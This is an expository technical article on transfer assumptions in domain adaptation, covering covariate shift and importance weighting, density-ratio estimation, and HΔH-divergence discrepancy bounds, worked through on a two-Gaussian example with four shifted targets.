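# Transfer assumptions in domain adaptation: covariate shift, discrepancy bounds and parametric shift, and where each fails

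## Why a transfer assumption is needed

Domain adaptation is the study of machine learning models that are trained on data from one distribution and used on data from another. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's company mailbox. When the same person installs it at home, where the mail is different, it starts to throw out private messages. A more serious case comes from *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, in which a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna reached 81.7% accuracy on Vienna data and 65.2% on images from Barcelona. The share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

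Foundation models learn from very wide mixtures of sources and often transfer better as a result, but this does not remove the problem. People still deploy them on a particular distribution that does not exactly match the training mixture, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these models as sharpening the question of transfer.

Labels from the new distribution are usually few or absent, so every method relies on a transfer assumption, a stated relation between the two distributions that makes labels from one informative about labels in the other. Three widely used assumptions are covariate shift, small discrepancy and parametric shift, and each fails under different conditions.

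### The setting

A domain is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x, such as scans or patient measurements, and their labels y. The labelled training data come from the source domain, pₛ, and the model will be used on the target domain, pₜ. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) use the example of predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol, with a hospital in Budapest as the source and one in Long Beach, California, as the target. The Budapest patients are younger on average, so a line that separates sick from healthy patients in Budapest separates them poorly in Long Beach.

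A classifier h assigns a label to each input. Its risk is its expected loss, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where ℓ(h(x), y) is the loss from predicting h(x) when the true label is y. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. The learner picks h from a hypothesis class H, such as all straight-line boundaries. The choice of H also sets the standard for judging the learner. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) compares the learner with the best classifier in H on the target, which may be far from perfect.

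The target risk splits into two parts:

Rₜ(h) = Rₛ(h) + [Rₜ(h) − Rₛ(h)]

Ordinary learning theory covers the first part. With enough source examples and a hypothesis class that is not too rich, the training error is close to Rₛ(h). *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the bracketed term the adaptation error. For a given classifier, collecting more source examples does not change this term.

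Overlap holds when every region of inputs that has positive probability under the target also has positive probability under the source. Without it, the learner must label kinds of input for which it has no labelled examples. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, adopts a stricter version for inputs and labels together, which requires any event with zero probability in the source to have zero probability in the target. Tasche calls this "rather strong". Plain overlap restricts only where the inputs fall, not how they are labelled, so it is not enough on its own as a transfer assumption.

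### What data the learner has

In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) defines a domain adaptation problem by the available samples, the assumed relation between source and target, and the learner's prior knowledge of the task. The samples come in a few standard combinations, and for each we can ask whether the data could replace the assumption.

In the most studied setting, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Kouw and Loog review only the single-source version of this case, which they regard as the minimal form of the problem. It is also common in practice. For example, a hospital can usually collect scans far more easily than it can get experts to annotate them.

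Sometimes a few target labels are also available. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, note that if the shift can be arbitrary, these labels generally cannot bring the error close to the best achievable, even with infinite source data and infinite unlabelled target data. If the source can have any relation to the target, source labels rule out nothing about the target, so the learner has only the few target labels to learn from. An assumption about the shift can reduce the number of target labels needed. In the linear models that Ha and Chen study, when the shift affects only a few directions of the data-generating process, that number grows with the number of those directions and not with the number of input variables.

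In the third setting, the learner has several labelled sources and an unlabelled target, as in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The learner can observe which parts of the distribution vary across the sources and which stay the same. This evidence applies to the target only if the target varies in the same way, which is again an assumption. Ng and colleagues note that without an assumption, infinitely many joint distributions fit the observed target inputs.

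Some problems combine these settings. In *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) have several sources and a few target labels but no unlabelled target data. In their experiments, this puts methods that need many target inputs at a disadvantage.

### Why the data leave the labelling rule open

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

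The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored in two ways. Under p(x)p(y|x), an input is drawn first, and then a label according to the labelling rule p(y|x). Under p(y)p(x|y), a class is drawn first, according to the class shares p(y), and then an input from that class. Both factorizations are always valid, but each makes it tempting to hold different factors fixed across domains.

With unlimited data in the first setting, the learner knows the whole source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs, pₜ(x). For any labelling rule q(y|x), the product pₜ(x) q(y|x) is a valid joint distribution whose input distribution matches the observed one exactly. So every q fits the data equally well, including rules unrelated to the source.

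With two classes, any q has a mirror image that swaps the two class probabilities at every input. A classifier that errs with probability e under q errs with probability 1 − e under the mirror image. Its error is therefore at least 50% under one of the two, so no learner can guarantee a lower error than a coin toss, whatever the sample size.

The same gap appears through the second factorisation. The target inputs are a mixture of the classes:

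pₜ(x) = pₜ(y=1) pₜ(x|y=1) + pₜ(y=0) pₜ(x|y=0)

The learner observes the left side. The right side contains an unknown class share and two unknown densities, and many combinations of these give the same total. This is why *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) treats class-conditional shift, a change in p(x|y), as ill-posed in general. Label shift assumes that the two densities are the same as in the source. The only unknown is then the share of class 1, which the target inputs determine as long as the two densities differ.

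A quantity is identifiable if the distributions that the learner can observe determine it uniquely. Without an assumption, the target labelling rule pₜ(y|x) is not identifiable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if pₜ(y|x) is. A team therefore needs an assumption even if it only wants to estimate its existing model's accuracy on unlabelled target data.

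Nor is it enough to know that the shift belongs to one of two respectable families. Garg and colleagues construct a source with two bell-shaped classes and a target whose inputs mix the same two bells in different proportions. Those inputs are compatible with label shift. They are equally compatible with covariate shift, and in general the two readings give a classifier different error rates. Someone has to decide which reading applies, and the data do not decide it. (Ben-David and colleagues go further, with theorems in which learning fails even after some popular assumptions are granted.)

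### The two-Gaussian example

A small example makes it possible to compare the assumptions on the same ground. Inputs are single numbers. In the source the two classes are equally common. Class 1 has inputs from N(1,1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and class 0 has inputs from N(−1,1). The ratio of the two densities at x is e^(2x), so by Bayes' rule

pₛ(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

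The probability of label 1 given x crosses one half at x = 0, so the best rule predicts 1 when x is above 0. The rule misclassifies an input that lies more than one standard deviation from its class mean in the direction of the other class, which happens 15.9% of the time in either class. No classifier does better on the source, because the two class distributions overlap.

Four targets depart from this source.

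- Target A draws its inputs from N(2,1) and keeps the source's p(y|x). Most inputs now fall where class 1 is common.
- Target B raises class 1 to 90% and leaves the inputs within each class alone, much as a test moved from general screening to a specialist clinic would meet more sick people with the same disease.
- Target C adds 1 to every input while the labels stay. A miscalibrated instrument would do this.
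- Target D swaps the labels, so that whatever was class 1 is now class 0.

The two factorisations have four pieces between them, and each target changes a different set.

| Target | Inputs, p(x) | Labelling rule, p(y given x) | Class shares, p(y) | Inputs within a class, p(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | changes | same | changes | changes |
| B | changes | changes | changes | same |
| C | changes | changes | same | changes |
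| D | same | changes | same | changes |

Target A is an example of covariate shift and B of label shift; C and D are neither. Concept shift, meaning any change in p(y|x), covers B, C and D, so the term does not distinguish between them. Overlap holds for all four because a normal density is never zero. D illustrates the mirror-image argument, since its inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs and a learner without target labels cannot distinguish it from a target where nothing has changed.

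### Three assumptions and how they divide

Covariate shift assumes that the input distribution changes while the labelling rule p(y|x) stays the same. The discrepancy approach assumes that the difference between the two domains is small when measured using classifiers in H, and that one classifier in H does well on both. Parametric shift assumes that the target differs from the source only through a finite number of unknown parameters, such as the amount added to every input in target C.

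Teshima and colleagues sorted the assumptions in the literature by whether they allow adaptation between distributions that look very different and whether they are nonparametric. They also named an application that suits each kind.

| Kind of assumption | Distributions can look very different | Free of parametric form | Suited application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric family or shift | yes | no | remote sensing |
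| Invariant distributions (covariate shift, label shift) | no | yes | brain–computer interfaces |
| Small discrepancy | no | yes | computer vision |
| Transferable parameter | yes | yes | computer vision |
| Shared mechanism | yes | yes | medical records |

A transferable parameter is a feature extractor that can be learned from the source and performs well on the target. The last row is the paper's own proposal, which assumes that the process generating the data stays fixed across domains.

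The table is useful, though Teshima and colleagues have a stake in its bottom row. In the first column, they count an identical p(y|x) as an apparent similarity, so covariate shift gets a "no". But the inputs can be far apart under covariate shift. If target A's inputs were moved to N(5,1), it would still be a case of covariate shift, even though the source and target inputs would barely overlap in samples of ordinary size.

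The rows are also not fully separate. Label shift is listed under invariance because p(x|y) does not change, but with two classes one number describes the entire change, so it is also parametric. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) obtain label shift as a special case of the exponential tilt, a parametric shift in which the log of the target-to-source density ratio within each class is linear in chosen features of x. Setting the slopes to zero leaves label shift. Similarly, Teshima and colleagues describe the discrepancy row's requirement that one classifier do well on both domains as a relaxation of covariate shift.

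### What a good assumption has to do

Ben-David and colleagues set three demands for a transfer assumption. An expert in the field of application should have a reliable intuition about whether, and how far, it holds for a given task. It should also be possible to state the assumption precisely in mathematics, and it should be strong enough to yield performance guarantees. They describe these demands as competing, and their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions then in use met them.

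When the data cannot show whether a transfer assumption holds, someone who understands the domain has to judge it. Kouw and Loog point out that, in practice, nobody can verify assumptions about p(y|x) or p(x|y) without target labels. Teshima and colleagues also rely on domain knowledge, because target data are too scarce for a test.

The question for a domain expert is often what causes what. Cheng and colleagues link covariate shift to cases where the inputs cause the label, and label shift to cases where the label causes the inputs. Their example is a patient record that contains age and sex along with X-rays and biomarkers. The disease did not cause the patient's age, and the symptoms did not cause the disease, so neither assumption fits the whole record. They instead assume that, within each demographic group, patients with the same disease status have the same distribution of symptoms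 in both domains, which is a claim a doctor can dispute.

The small-discrepancy assumption is harder for a doctor to assess. A cardiologist may well have a view on whether a given age and cholesterol level carry the same risk of heart disease in Budapest and in Long Beach, but clinical experience doesn't prepare anyone to judge whether a single straight line through age and cholesterol classifies both sets of patients well.

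## Covariate shift: the labelling rule stays the same

Under covariate shift, the hospitals in Budapest and Long Beach can see very different mixes of patients, as long as patients with the same record have the same risk at both.

### Where the assumption is most credible

The best case is one where somebody chose the labelled examples by looking only at x. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease for all its patients but has labels only for those whom a doctor sent for a test. Write s = 1 for a tested patient. By Bayes' rule

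p(y | x, s=1) = p(y | x) · P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1 | x)

If the doctor decided whom to test using only the record x, then P(s=1 | x, y) equals P(s=1 | x) and the fraction is 1. The tested patients then have the same labelling rule as everyone else, and this requires no assumption about how the disease works.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a harder version, in which a second hospital wants to know how well a model will do on its own patients, but the first hospital has tested only some of the patients in its data. They give each tested patient two weights. One corrects for the different mix of patients at the second hospital. The other is one divided by the patient's chance of being tested given their record, so a patient with a one-in-four chance counts four times. They also use a model of the loss to reduce bias. On health records from the eICU database,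 their estimates came closer to the true error than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

The condition on the doctor is easily violated. Suppose 20% of patients with identical records are sick, but the doctor also notices how ill they look and tests 80% of the sick ones and 40% of the healthy ones. A third of the tested patients are then sick, so a model trained on them estimates a 33% risk for a record whose true risk is 20%. Ulichney and Coston point out that such hidden selection can look like concept shift, and that we can't tell directly from the data whether selection depended on x alone.

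Covariate shift is also credible when the inputs cause or determine the label. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give image, text and speech classification as motivating cases. An annotator who sees only the photograph should give it the same label whichever collection it came from, provided both collections use the same instructions. Similarly, if smoking damages the heart in the same way everywhere, a city with more smokers has more heart disease, but the risk per smoker is the same. The argument for disease is weaker than the one from selection, because the recorded inputs rarely include all the causes.

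### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the learner can write the target risk as an average over the source:

Rₜ(h) = ∫ pₜ(x) Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) dx

= ∫ pₛ(x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) dx

= Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], where w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

The first line is the definition of the target risk with the source's p(y|x) in place of the target's, and it is the only step that uses the assumption. The second line multiplies and divides by pₛ(x), which requires overlap. Without overlap, learning is impossible in general unless the classifier may decline to answer. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) studies classifiers that may do so. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, so an input that is three times as common in the target as in the source has weight 3. The learner minimises the weighted training error, which requires no target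 labels.

Shimodaira introduced this correction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) for cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population in known ways. Shimodaira also showed that the correction is not always a good idea.

### When the weights matter

A model class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true labelling rule. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting straight lines to a quadratic. Suppose, for instance, that y = x² exactly, with source inputs from N(0,1) and target inputs from N(1,1). The best line on the source is flat, y = 1, because the curve rises equally on both sides of zero. The best line on the target is y = 2x, which has a mean squared error of 2 there,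 compared with 7 for the flat line. More source data only brings an unweighted learner closer to the flat line, but it brings a learner with the right weights closer to y = 2x.

If the learner fits quadratics instead, both versions recover y = x², so the weights make no difference. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the general result for models that predict probabilities. At each x, the expected log-loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal p(y|x). If some parameter value achieves this at every x, it is the best choice for any distribution of inputs, including both the source and the target.

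In that case the weights only add noise. Shimodaira proved that, in large samples, equal weights are best for a correct model and density-ratio weights are best for a misspecified one. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere between the two, and Shimodaira proposed selecting them with an information criterion, a score that estimates the expected loss.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the first half of this result. They proved that for a wide range of correct parametric models, no method of any kind beats ordinary maximum likelihood on the source by more than a constant factor, once the sample is large enough. Its excess loss on the target is of order

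Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source examples and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data in a domain constrain each parameter. The source information determines how precisely the learner knows the parameters, and the target information determines how much an error in them costs. In linear regression with d inputs, a source N(0, I) and a target of the same shape centred at a point α, the expression becomes (‖α‖² + d)/n. With ten inputs, moving the target a distance of 1 raises the numerator from 10 to 11. Moving it a distance of 10 raises it to 110.

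Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, which would make weighting unnecessary in much of current practice. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious, showing that even very flexible models can be misspecified, for instance when a method that fits smooth functions is used to learn a function with a jump. The function that the learner approaches then depends on the weights, as it did for the straight line. They also describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural network classifier early in training but hardly at all once the network had separated the classes. This is expected if a network can fit every training example, since a loss near zero stays near zero whatever its weight, but such a network can still be wrong between the training examples.

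### The cost of weighting on target A

Target A moves the inputs to N(2,1) and keeps the labelling rule, so the source rule's boundary, x = 0, is still the best one. The source rule errs on about 6.0% of target A's inputs, compared with 15.9% in the source, because most inputs now lie well to the right of the boundary.

A learner who weights anyway uses

w(x) = 2e^(x−1.5) / (1 + e^(−2x))

An input at −1 gets a weight of 0.02 and an input at 3 gets 8.9. A few source examples on the far right therefore dominate the training error. The mean squared weight measures how bad this is. Averaging w² over the source is the same as averaging w over the target, and w is never more than 2e^(x−1.5), so

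Eₛ[w²] = Eₜ[w] ≤ Eₜ[2e^(x−1.5)] = 2e ≈ 5.4

The exact value of Eₛ[w²] is 5.36. If the noise in the losses is about equal across inputs, an average over n weighted examples is as noisy as an average over n/Eₛ[w²] unweighted ones. A weighted average over 1,000 source examples is then as noisy as an unweighted average over about 187.

The size of this effect depends on the model. Logistic regression with a single slope, p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), contains the true rule at β = 2. In large samples, using the exact weights roughly triples this model's excess log-loss on target A. The increase is smaller than 5.4 because the largest weights fall on inputs far from the boundary, where the labels carry little information about the slope.

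Weighting quickly becomes less effective as the domains move apart. If the target's inputs came from N(5,1), the mean squared weight would be about 18 million, and a million source examples would be worth less than one target example, even though the source rule would still be optimal. The mean squared weight can even be infinite for continuous inputs, as Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) warn. For two normal distributions with the same mean, it is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

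### How fast a learner can improve

The rate at which the error falls with more source data depends on how thinly the source covers the places where target inputs land. The bluntest measure is B, the largest value of the density ratio. Ma and colleagues analysed its effect on kernel ridge regression, which fits a function f by minimising

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ is large for rough functions, and λ sets how heavily roughness is penalised. Although this objective contains no weights, Ma and colleagues proved that, with a suitable λ, the function that minimises it has a worst-case error within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can guarantee knowing only that the ratio is at most B. For one standard family of functions, the error is of order (B/n)^(2/3), leaving out the noise level and logarithms. Raising B from 1 to 8 therefore multiplies the error by four,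 as would losing seven eighths of the data. The learner needs only the bound B, not the ratio itself, to choose λ, and a larger B calls for a smaller λ.

This guarantee no longer holds if, instead of penalising roughness, the learner minimises the training error among all functions no rougher than the true one. This second method is also optimal without a shift. However, Ma and colleagues constructed problems with B growing as n^(2/3) in which its worst-case error never falls below a fixed constant, while that of kernel ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). The hard limit on roughness makes the learner choose the function within that limit that best fits the source data, which can fit the target very poorly. Kernel ridge regression with a small λ can choose functions considerably rougher than the true one, and it needs this flexibility under covariate shift.

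These results are compatible with the case for weights, because Ma and colleagues assume that the true function is in the space the learner chooses from. Their theorem for unweighted regression also does not cover target A, where the density ratio grows without limit as x increases. For unbounded ratios, they replace B with a bound V² on the mean squared weight and use weights, cutting off any that exceed √(nV²). With 1,000 examples and V² = 5.4 for target A, the cut-off is about 73. Only inputs beyond x = 5.1 have weights that large, so the cut-off would almost never apply.

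Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure coverage differently, with a transfer exponent γ. The exponent is γ if, in a ball of radius r around a target input, the ratio of source probability to target probability shrinks no faster than r^γ as r shrinks. A value of zero means that the source covers every neighbourhood at least in proportion to the target, and larger values make source labels less useful. Suppose the target is uniform on [0,1] and the source has density 2x there. Near zero, a ball of radius r holds probability r² in the source and r in the target, so γ is 1. The density ratio is 1/(2x), whose mean square under the source is infinite, so the importance weights have infinite variance. Nearby source examples still provide a good deal of information about the labels near zero, which the variance alone would not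 reveal.

The mean squared weight can also be finite while the transfer exponent is infinite, as with Ma and colleagues' example of normal distributions with the same mean and different scales. So neither measure replaces the other. Kpotufe and Martinet use the transfer exponent, γ, to work out how much target labels would improve results, which ranges from very little to dramatically. They also extend a procedure that requests target labels only when those labels help and doesn't require γ in advance.

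Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, deals with inputs that have no upper or lower limit, for which the transfer exponent breaks down. The paper's measure is the transfer function,

T(a) = Eₜ[pₛ(x)^(−a)]

which is large when target inputs often fall where the source density is low. The largest a that keeps it finite, a\*, governs the rate. For a function of one input whose slope is bounded, the error without a shift typically falls as n^(−2/3), and with source labels alone it falls roughly as n to the power −min(a\*, 2/3). If both domains have exponential distributions and the target's density decays half as fast as the source's, a\* is 1/2 and the rate slows to about n^(−1/2).

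Zamolodtchikov also found that combining labels from the two domains can give a lower error than using the better of the two sets alone. In the exponential example with 10,000 source labels and 1,000 target labels, either set alone gives an error of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rate for the combined data is close to (nm)^(−1/3), where m is the number of target labels, which gives an error of about 0.005. The combined estimate relies mostly on source labels where inputs are common and on target labels in the tail. The theory requires densities that do not change too abruptly. Exponential distributions meet this condition but normal ones do not, so the rates do not carry over directly to the two-Gaussian example.

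### Estimating the density ratio, or avoiding it

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the weights, but in practice it has to estimate them from source and target inputs. One way is to pool equal numbers of both and train a classifier to tell them apart. If c(x) is the probability that an input x came from the target, the weight is the density ratio c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Where the weight is large, a small error in c(x) changes it a lot. In target A, the correct c(3) is about 0.90, which gives a weight of 8.9. An estimate of 0.95 would raise the weight to 19.

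Least-squares importance fitting estimates the ratio directly. It finds the function r that minimises ½Eₛ[r²] − Eₜ[r], which differs from ½Eₛ[(r − w)²] only by a constant. Both terms are averages that the learner can compute without knowing w. Other methods choose weights that make the source inputs match the target inputs on a set of summary features. A common way to keep the weights bounded is to replace the ratio with a relative version whose denominator is a mixture of both densities. However, weighting by this version no longer gives the target risk exactly.

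Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, study a way to make errors in the ratio matter less, which Kato and colleagues proposed in 2023. The learner first makes a rough estimate r of the ratio and a rough prediction g of the labels. It then chooses the f that minimises

source average of r(x)[(y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))²] + target average of (g(x) − f(x))²

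The second average treats g's predictions as if they were target labels. The first uses real source labels to correct for g's mistakes. If f\* is the true regression function, the expected value of the whole expression differs from the target risk by

Eₛ[(r − w)(f\* − g)(f\* + g − 2f)]

plus a constant that doesn't depend on f. The error in the ratio appears only multiplied by the error in g, so if either estimate is right the term vanishes. Lee and Ma turned this into a guarantee for finite samples. If both estimates improve only as n^(−1/4), their product falls as n^(−1/2), whereas plain weighting would need the ratio estimate alone to improve that fast. Their bound does assume that the model class contains f\*, which is the case where a learner has least reason to use weights in the first place.

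Target-induced loss tilting removes the ratio from the procedure altogether. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, train two functions together, a predictor f and an auxiliary function b, by minimising

source average of (f(x) + b(x) − y)² + λ · target average of b(x)²

and then throw b away. The auxiliary function is free to absorb errors on inputs that only the source contains, but it has to stay small on target inputs, so f must be accurate there. To see what this does, fix f and write Δ(x) for its error at x. The best b(x) is −Δ(x) · pₛ(x)/(pₛ(x) + λpₜ(x)). Substituting it back and dividing by λ leaves, apart from a constant,

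Eₜ[Δ(x)² · pₛ(x) / (pₛ(x) + λpₜ(x))]

This is the target's squared error weighted by a factor between 0 and 1. It is equivalent to the source's squared error with importance weights that never exceed 1/λ. A smaller λ brings the criterion closer to the true target risk but makes the estimate noisier.

In Yamamoto and Wainwright's regression experiments, the method did better on the target than both source-only training and importance weighting with the exact ratio. The second result fits the earlier point that even exact weights can be too noisy to use. They then tried the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, training a model to imitate another model's outputs while the mix of images shifted. It again improved on source-only training, and also on standard imitation methods. They emphasise that the factor stays bounded even if the two domains share no inputs,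 but it is zero wherever the source density is zero, so errors on those inputs do not count.

Estimating the target risk of a fixed classifier is easier and needs neither weights nor a second function. For each target input, the learner can find the nearest source example and use the classifier's loss on it. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proved that this works on unbounded inputs if, among other conditions, the mean squared density ratio is finite. The target may have heavier tails than the source, but roughly less than twice as heavy. With n source examples and m target inputs, the mean squared error of the estimate falls as 1/n + 1/m if the inputs have one or two dimensions and the expected loss varies smoothly enough.

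### Target B: exact weights and the wrong answer

All these methods assume that p(y|x) is the same in both domains. In target B, where the share of class 1 rises from 50% to 90%, the odds of class 1 are nine times higher at every x:

log [pₜ(y=1|x) / pₜ(y=0|x)] = 2x + log 9

The best boundary is where this equals zero, at x = −(log 9)/2 ≈ −1.10. It misclassifies 1.8% of class 1 and 53.9% of class 0, or 7.0% of all inputs. The source rule, with its boundary at 0, still misclassifies 15.9% of each class, and therefore of all inputs. Always predicting class 1 would misclassify only 10%.

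Suppose that the learner knows the density ratio of the inputs exactly. It is

w(x) = 0.2 + 1.6 / (1 + e^(−2x))

which always lies between 0.2 and 1.8. By every measure of difficulty above, this is an easy problem: there is overlap, B is 1.8 and the variance is small. But the weighted source risk is the error that a classifier would have if target B's inputs came with the source's labelling rule. For the source rule this gives 15.9%, which happens to be correct because the example is symmetric. For the boundary at −1.10 it gives about 22%, when the true figure is 7.0%. So the learner prefers the source rule, and with more data it only becomes more certain of it.

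Better ratio estimation doesn't help, because the ratio was already exact. A more flexible model doesn't help either, because the source rule is already the correct rule for the weighted data. The correct weights depend on the label instead of the input, and are 1.8 for every example of class 1 and 0.2 for every example of class 0. To find them, the learner has to assume label shift and estimate the new class shares.

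### The assumption depends on which inputs are recorded

Target B may still be a case of covariate shift if the inputs include more than x. Suppose half the source population has a risk factor z. Class 1 contains 90% of the people with z and 10% of those without it. Given the class, z has no effect on x. The source then has equal classes with inputs from N(1,1) and N(−1,1), as before. Now suppose the target is a clinic that sees only people with z. Its class 1 share is 90% and the inputs within each class are unchanged, so in terms of x alone it is target B.

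If the hospital recorded both x and z, there is no concept shift, because p(y | x, z) is the same in both places and only the distribution of z has changed. The density ratio is 2 for people with the risk factor and 0 for everyone else, so the learner drops half the source data and finds the boundary at −1.10. If the hospital recorded only x, input weights cannot solve the problem.

The general formula for leaving out z is

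p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

The first factor may be perfectly stable. If the second differs between the domains, the left side will usually differ too.

A transformation of the inputs can have the same effect. Target A is a case of covariate shift in x, but suppose the learner keeps only |x|, the distance from zero. In the source, positive and negative inputs are equally common at any distance, so class 1 has a probability of 50% whatever |x| is. In target A, nearly all inputs at a distance of 1 are at +1, and class 1 has a probability of 87% there. The labelling rule for |x| has therefore changed, even though the rule for x hasn't. A one-to-one transformation, such as a change of units, is safe because it never merges inputs that have different labelling probabilities.

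Adding a feature can break the covariate shift assumption. Suppose that age affects a disease in the same way at two hospitals, but the second hospital's blood test reads one unit too high, like the instrument in target C. The risk at a given age is the same at both hospitals, but the risk at a given age and test result is not. Covariate shift therefore holds for a model that uses age alone but not for one that also uses the blood test.

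## Discrepancy bounds: the domains look alike to the model class

Covariate shift assumes that every input has the same label probabilities in both domains. The small-discrepancy assumption concerns only the classifiers the learner might choose, and it can hold even when the labelling rule changes and overlap fails.

Suppose the source contains the even numbers from 0 to 998, all equally common, with label 1 from 500 upwards. The target contains the odd numbers from 1 to 999, also equally common, with label 1 from 510 upwards. The domains share no inputs, so importance weights are useless. But suppose the hypothesis class H consists of one-sided thresholds, which predict 1 from some cut-off upwards. A cut-off of 500 classifies every source input correctly and misclassifies five of the 500 target inputs, an error of 1%.

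Transfer works here because any two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and every such run contains almost as many even numbers as odd ones, so comparing thresholds reveals hardly any difference between the domains. Transfer also depends on a single threshold doing well on both domains. If the class could pick out the even numbers, the same two domains would look completely different.

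### The bound and its proof

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) turned this idea into the best-known bound in the field. The paper starts with a cruder bound that compares the two input distributions over all possible regions. Nobody can estimate that difference accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts regions where no classifier in H could go wrong. The paper therefore replaces it with a difference measured only over regions where two classifiers in H disagree.

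Let Dₛ(h, h′) be the probability that h and h′ give different answers on a source input, and Dₜ(h, h′) the same probability on a target input. The HΔH-divergence is

d = 2 · max |Dₛ(h, h′) − Dₜ(h, h′)|

where the maximum is over all pairs in H. (HΔH is the name for the collection of regions where two members of H disagree.) Half the divergence, d/2, is the discrepancy, which lies between 0 and 1. The joint error is

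λ = min [Rₛ(h) + Rₜ(h)]

where the minimum is over all h in H. It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ of the previous section. Then for every h in H,

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + d/2 + λ

Let h\* be the classifier that reaches the joint error. The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreements. If h is wrong on an input, either h\* is also wrong there or h and h\* disagree.

1. Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₜ(h\*) + Dₜ(h, h\*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
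2. Dₜ(h, h\*) ≤ Dₛ(h, h\*) + d/2, because no pair in H changes its disagreement by more than d/2 between the domains.
3. Dₛ(h, h\*) ≤ Rₛ(h) + Rₛ(h\*), because two classifiers can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives Rₛ(h) + d/2 + Rₛ(h\*) + Rₜ(h\*), and the last two terms are λ. The bound does not contain the density ratio, and it depends on the labelling rules only through the errors of h and h\*. In the example with even and odd numbers, the discrepancy is 0.002 and λ is 0.01, so the bound for the cut-off at 500 is 1.2%, while the true error is 1%.

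### Target C

The bound is much looser on the two-Gaussian example. Target C adds 1 to every input, so the inputs of its two classes follow N(2,1) and N(0,1). H is again the set of one-sided thresholds, including the two extreme ones that each assign every input to a single class.

The source rule, with its cut-off at 0, has a source error of 0.159. The largest difference that thresholds can reveal is at 0.5, since 37.9% of source inputs and 62.1% of target inputs lie above it. The discrepancy is therefore 0.242. The best compromise is also a cut-off of 0.5, which has an error of 0.188 in each domain, so λ is 0.375. The bound is

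0.159 + 0.242 + 0.375 = 0.776

The source rule's true error on target C is 0.261. Guessing by coin toss would give an error of 0.5, so the guarantee has no practical value here.

Most of the slack comes from the last two steps of the proof. Step 1 only raises the figure from 0.261 to 0.305. Step 2 adds the full discrepancy of 0.242, although the source rule and the compromise disagree on 12.1% of source inputs and 11.8% of target inputs, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, and a different pair attains it. Step 3 replaces the 12.1% with the sum of the two classifiers' source errors, 34.6%. Most of those errors come from label noise and are shared by both classifiers, so they don't produce disagreement. Later bounds address one or the other of these weaknesses.

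### Estimating the divergence

The learner can estimate the divergence from unlabeled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues give every source input the label 0 and every target input the label 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier mistakes a fraction a of the source inputs for target inputs, and a fraction b of the target inputs for source inputs, the discrepancy is 1 − (a + b). On target C, the best domain classifier has its threshold at 0.5 and misclassifies 37.9% of the inputs from each domain, which again gives 0.242.

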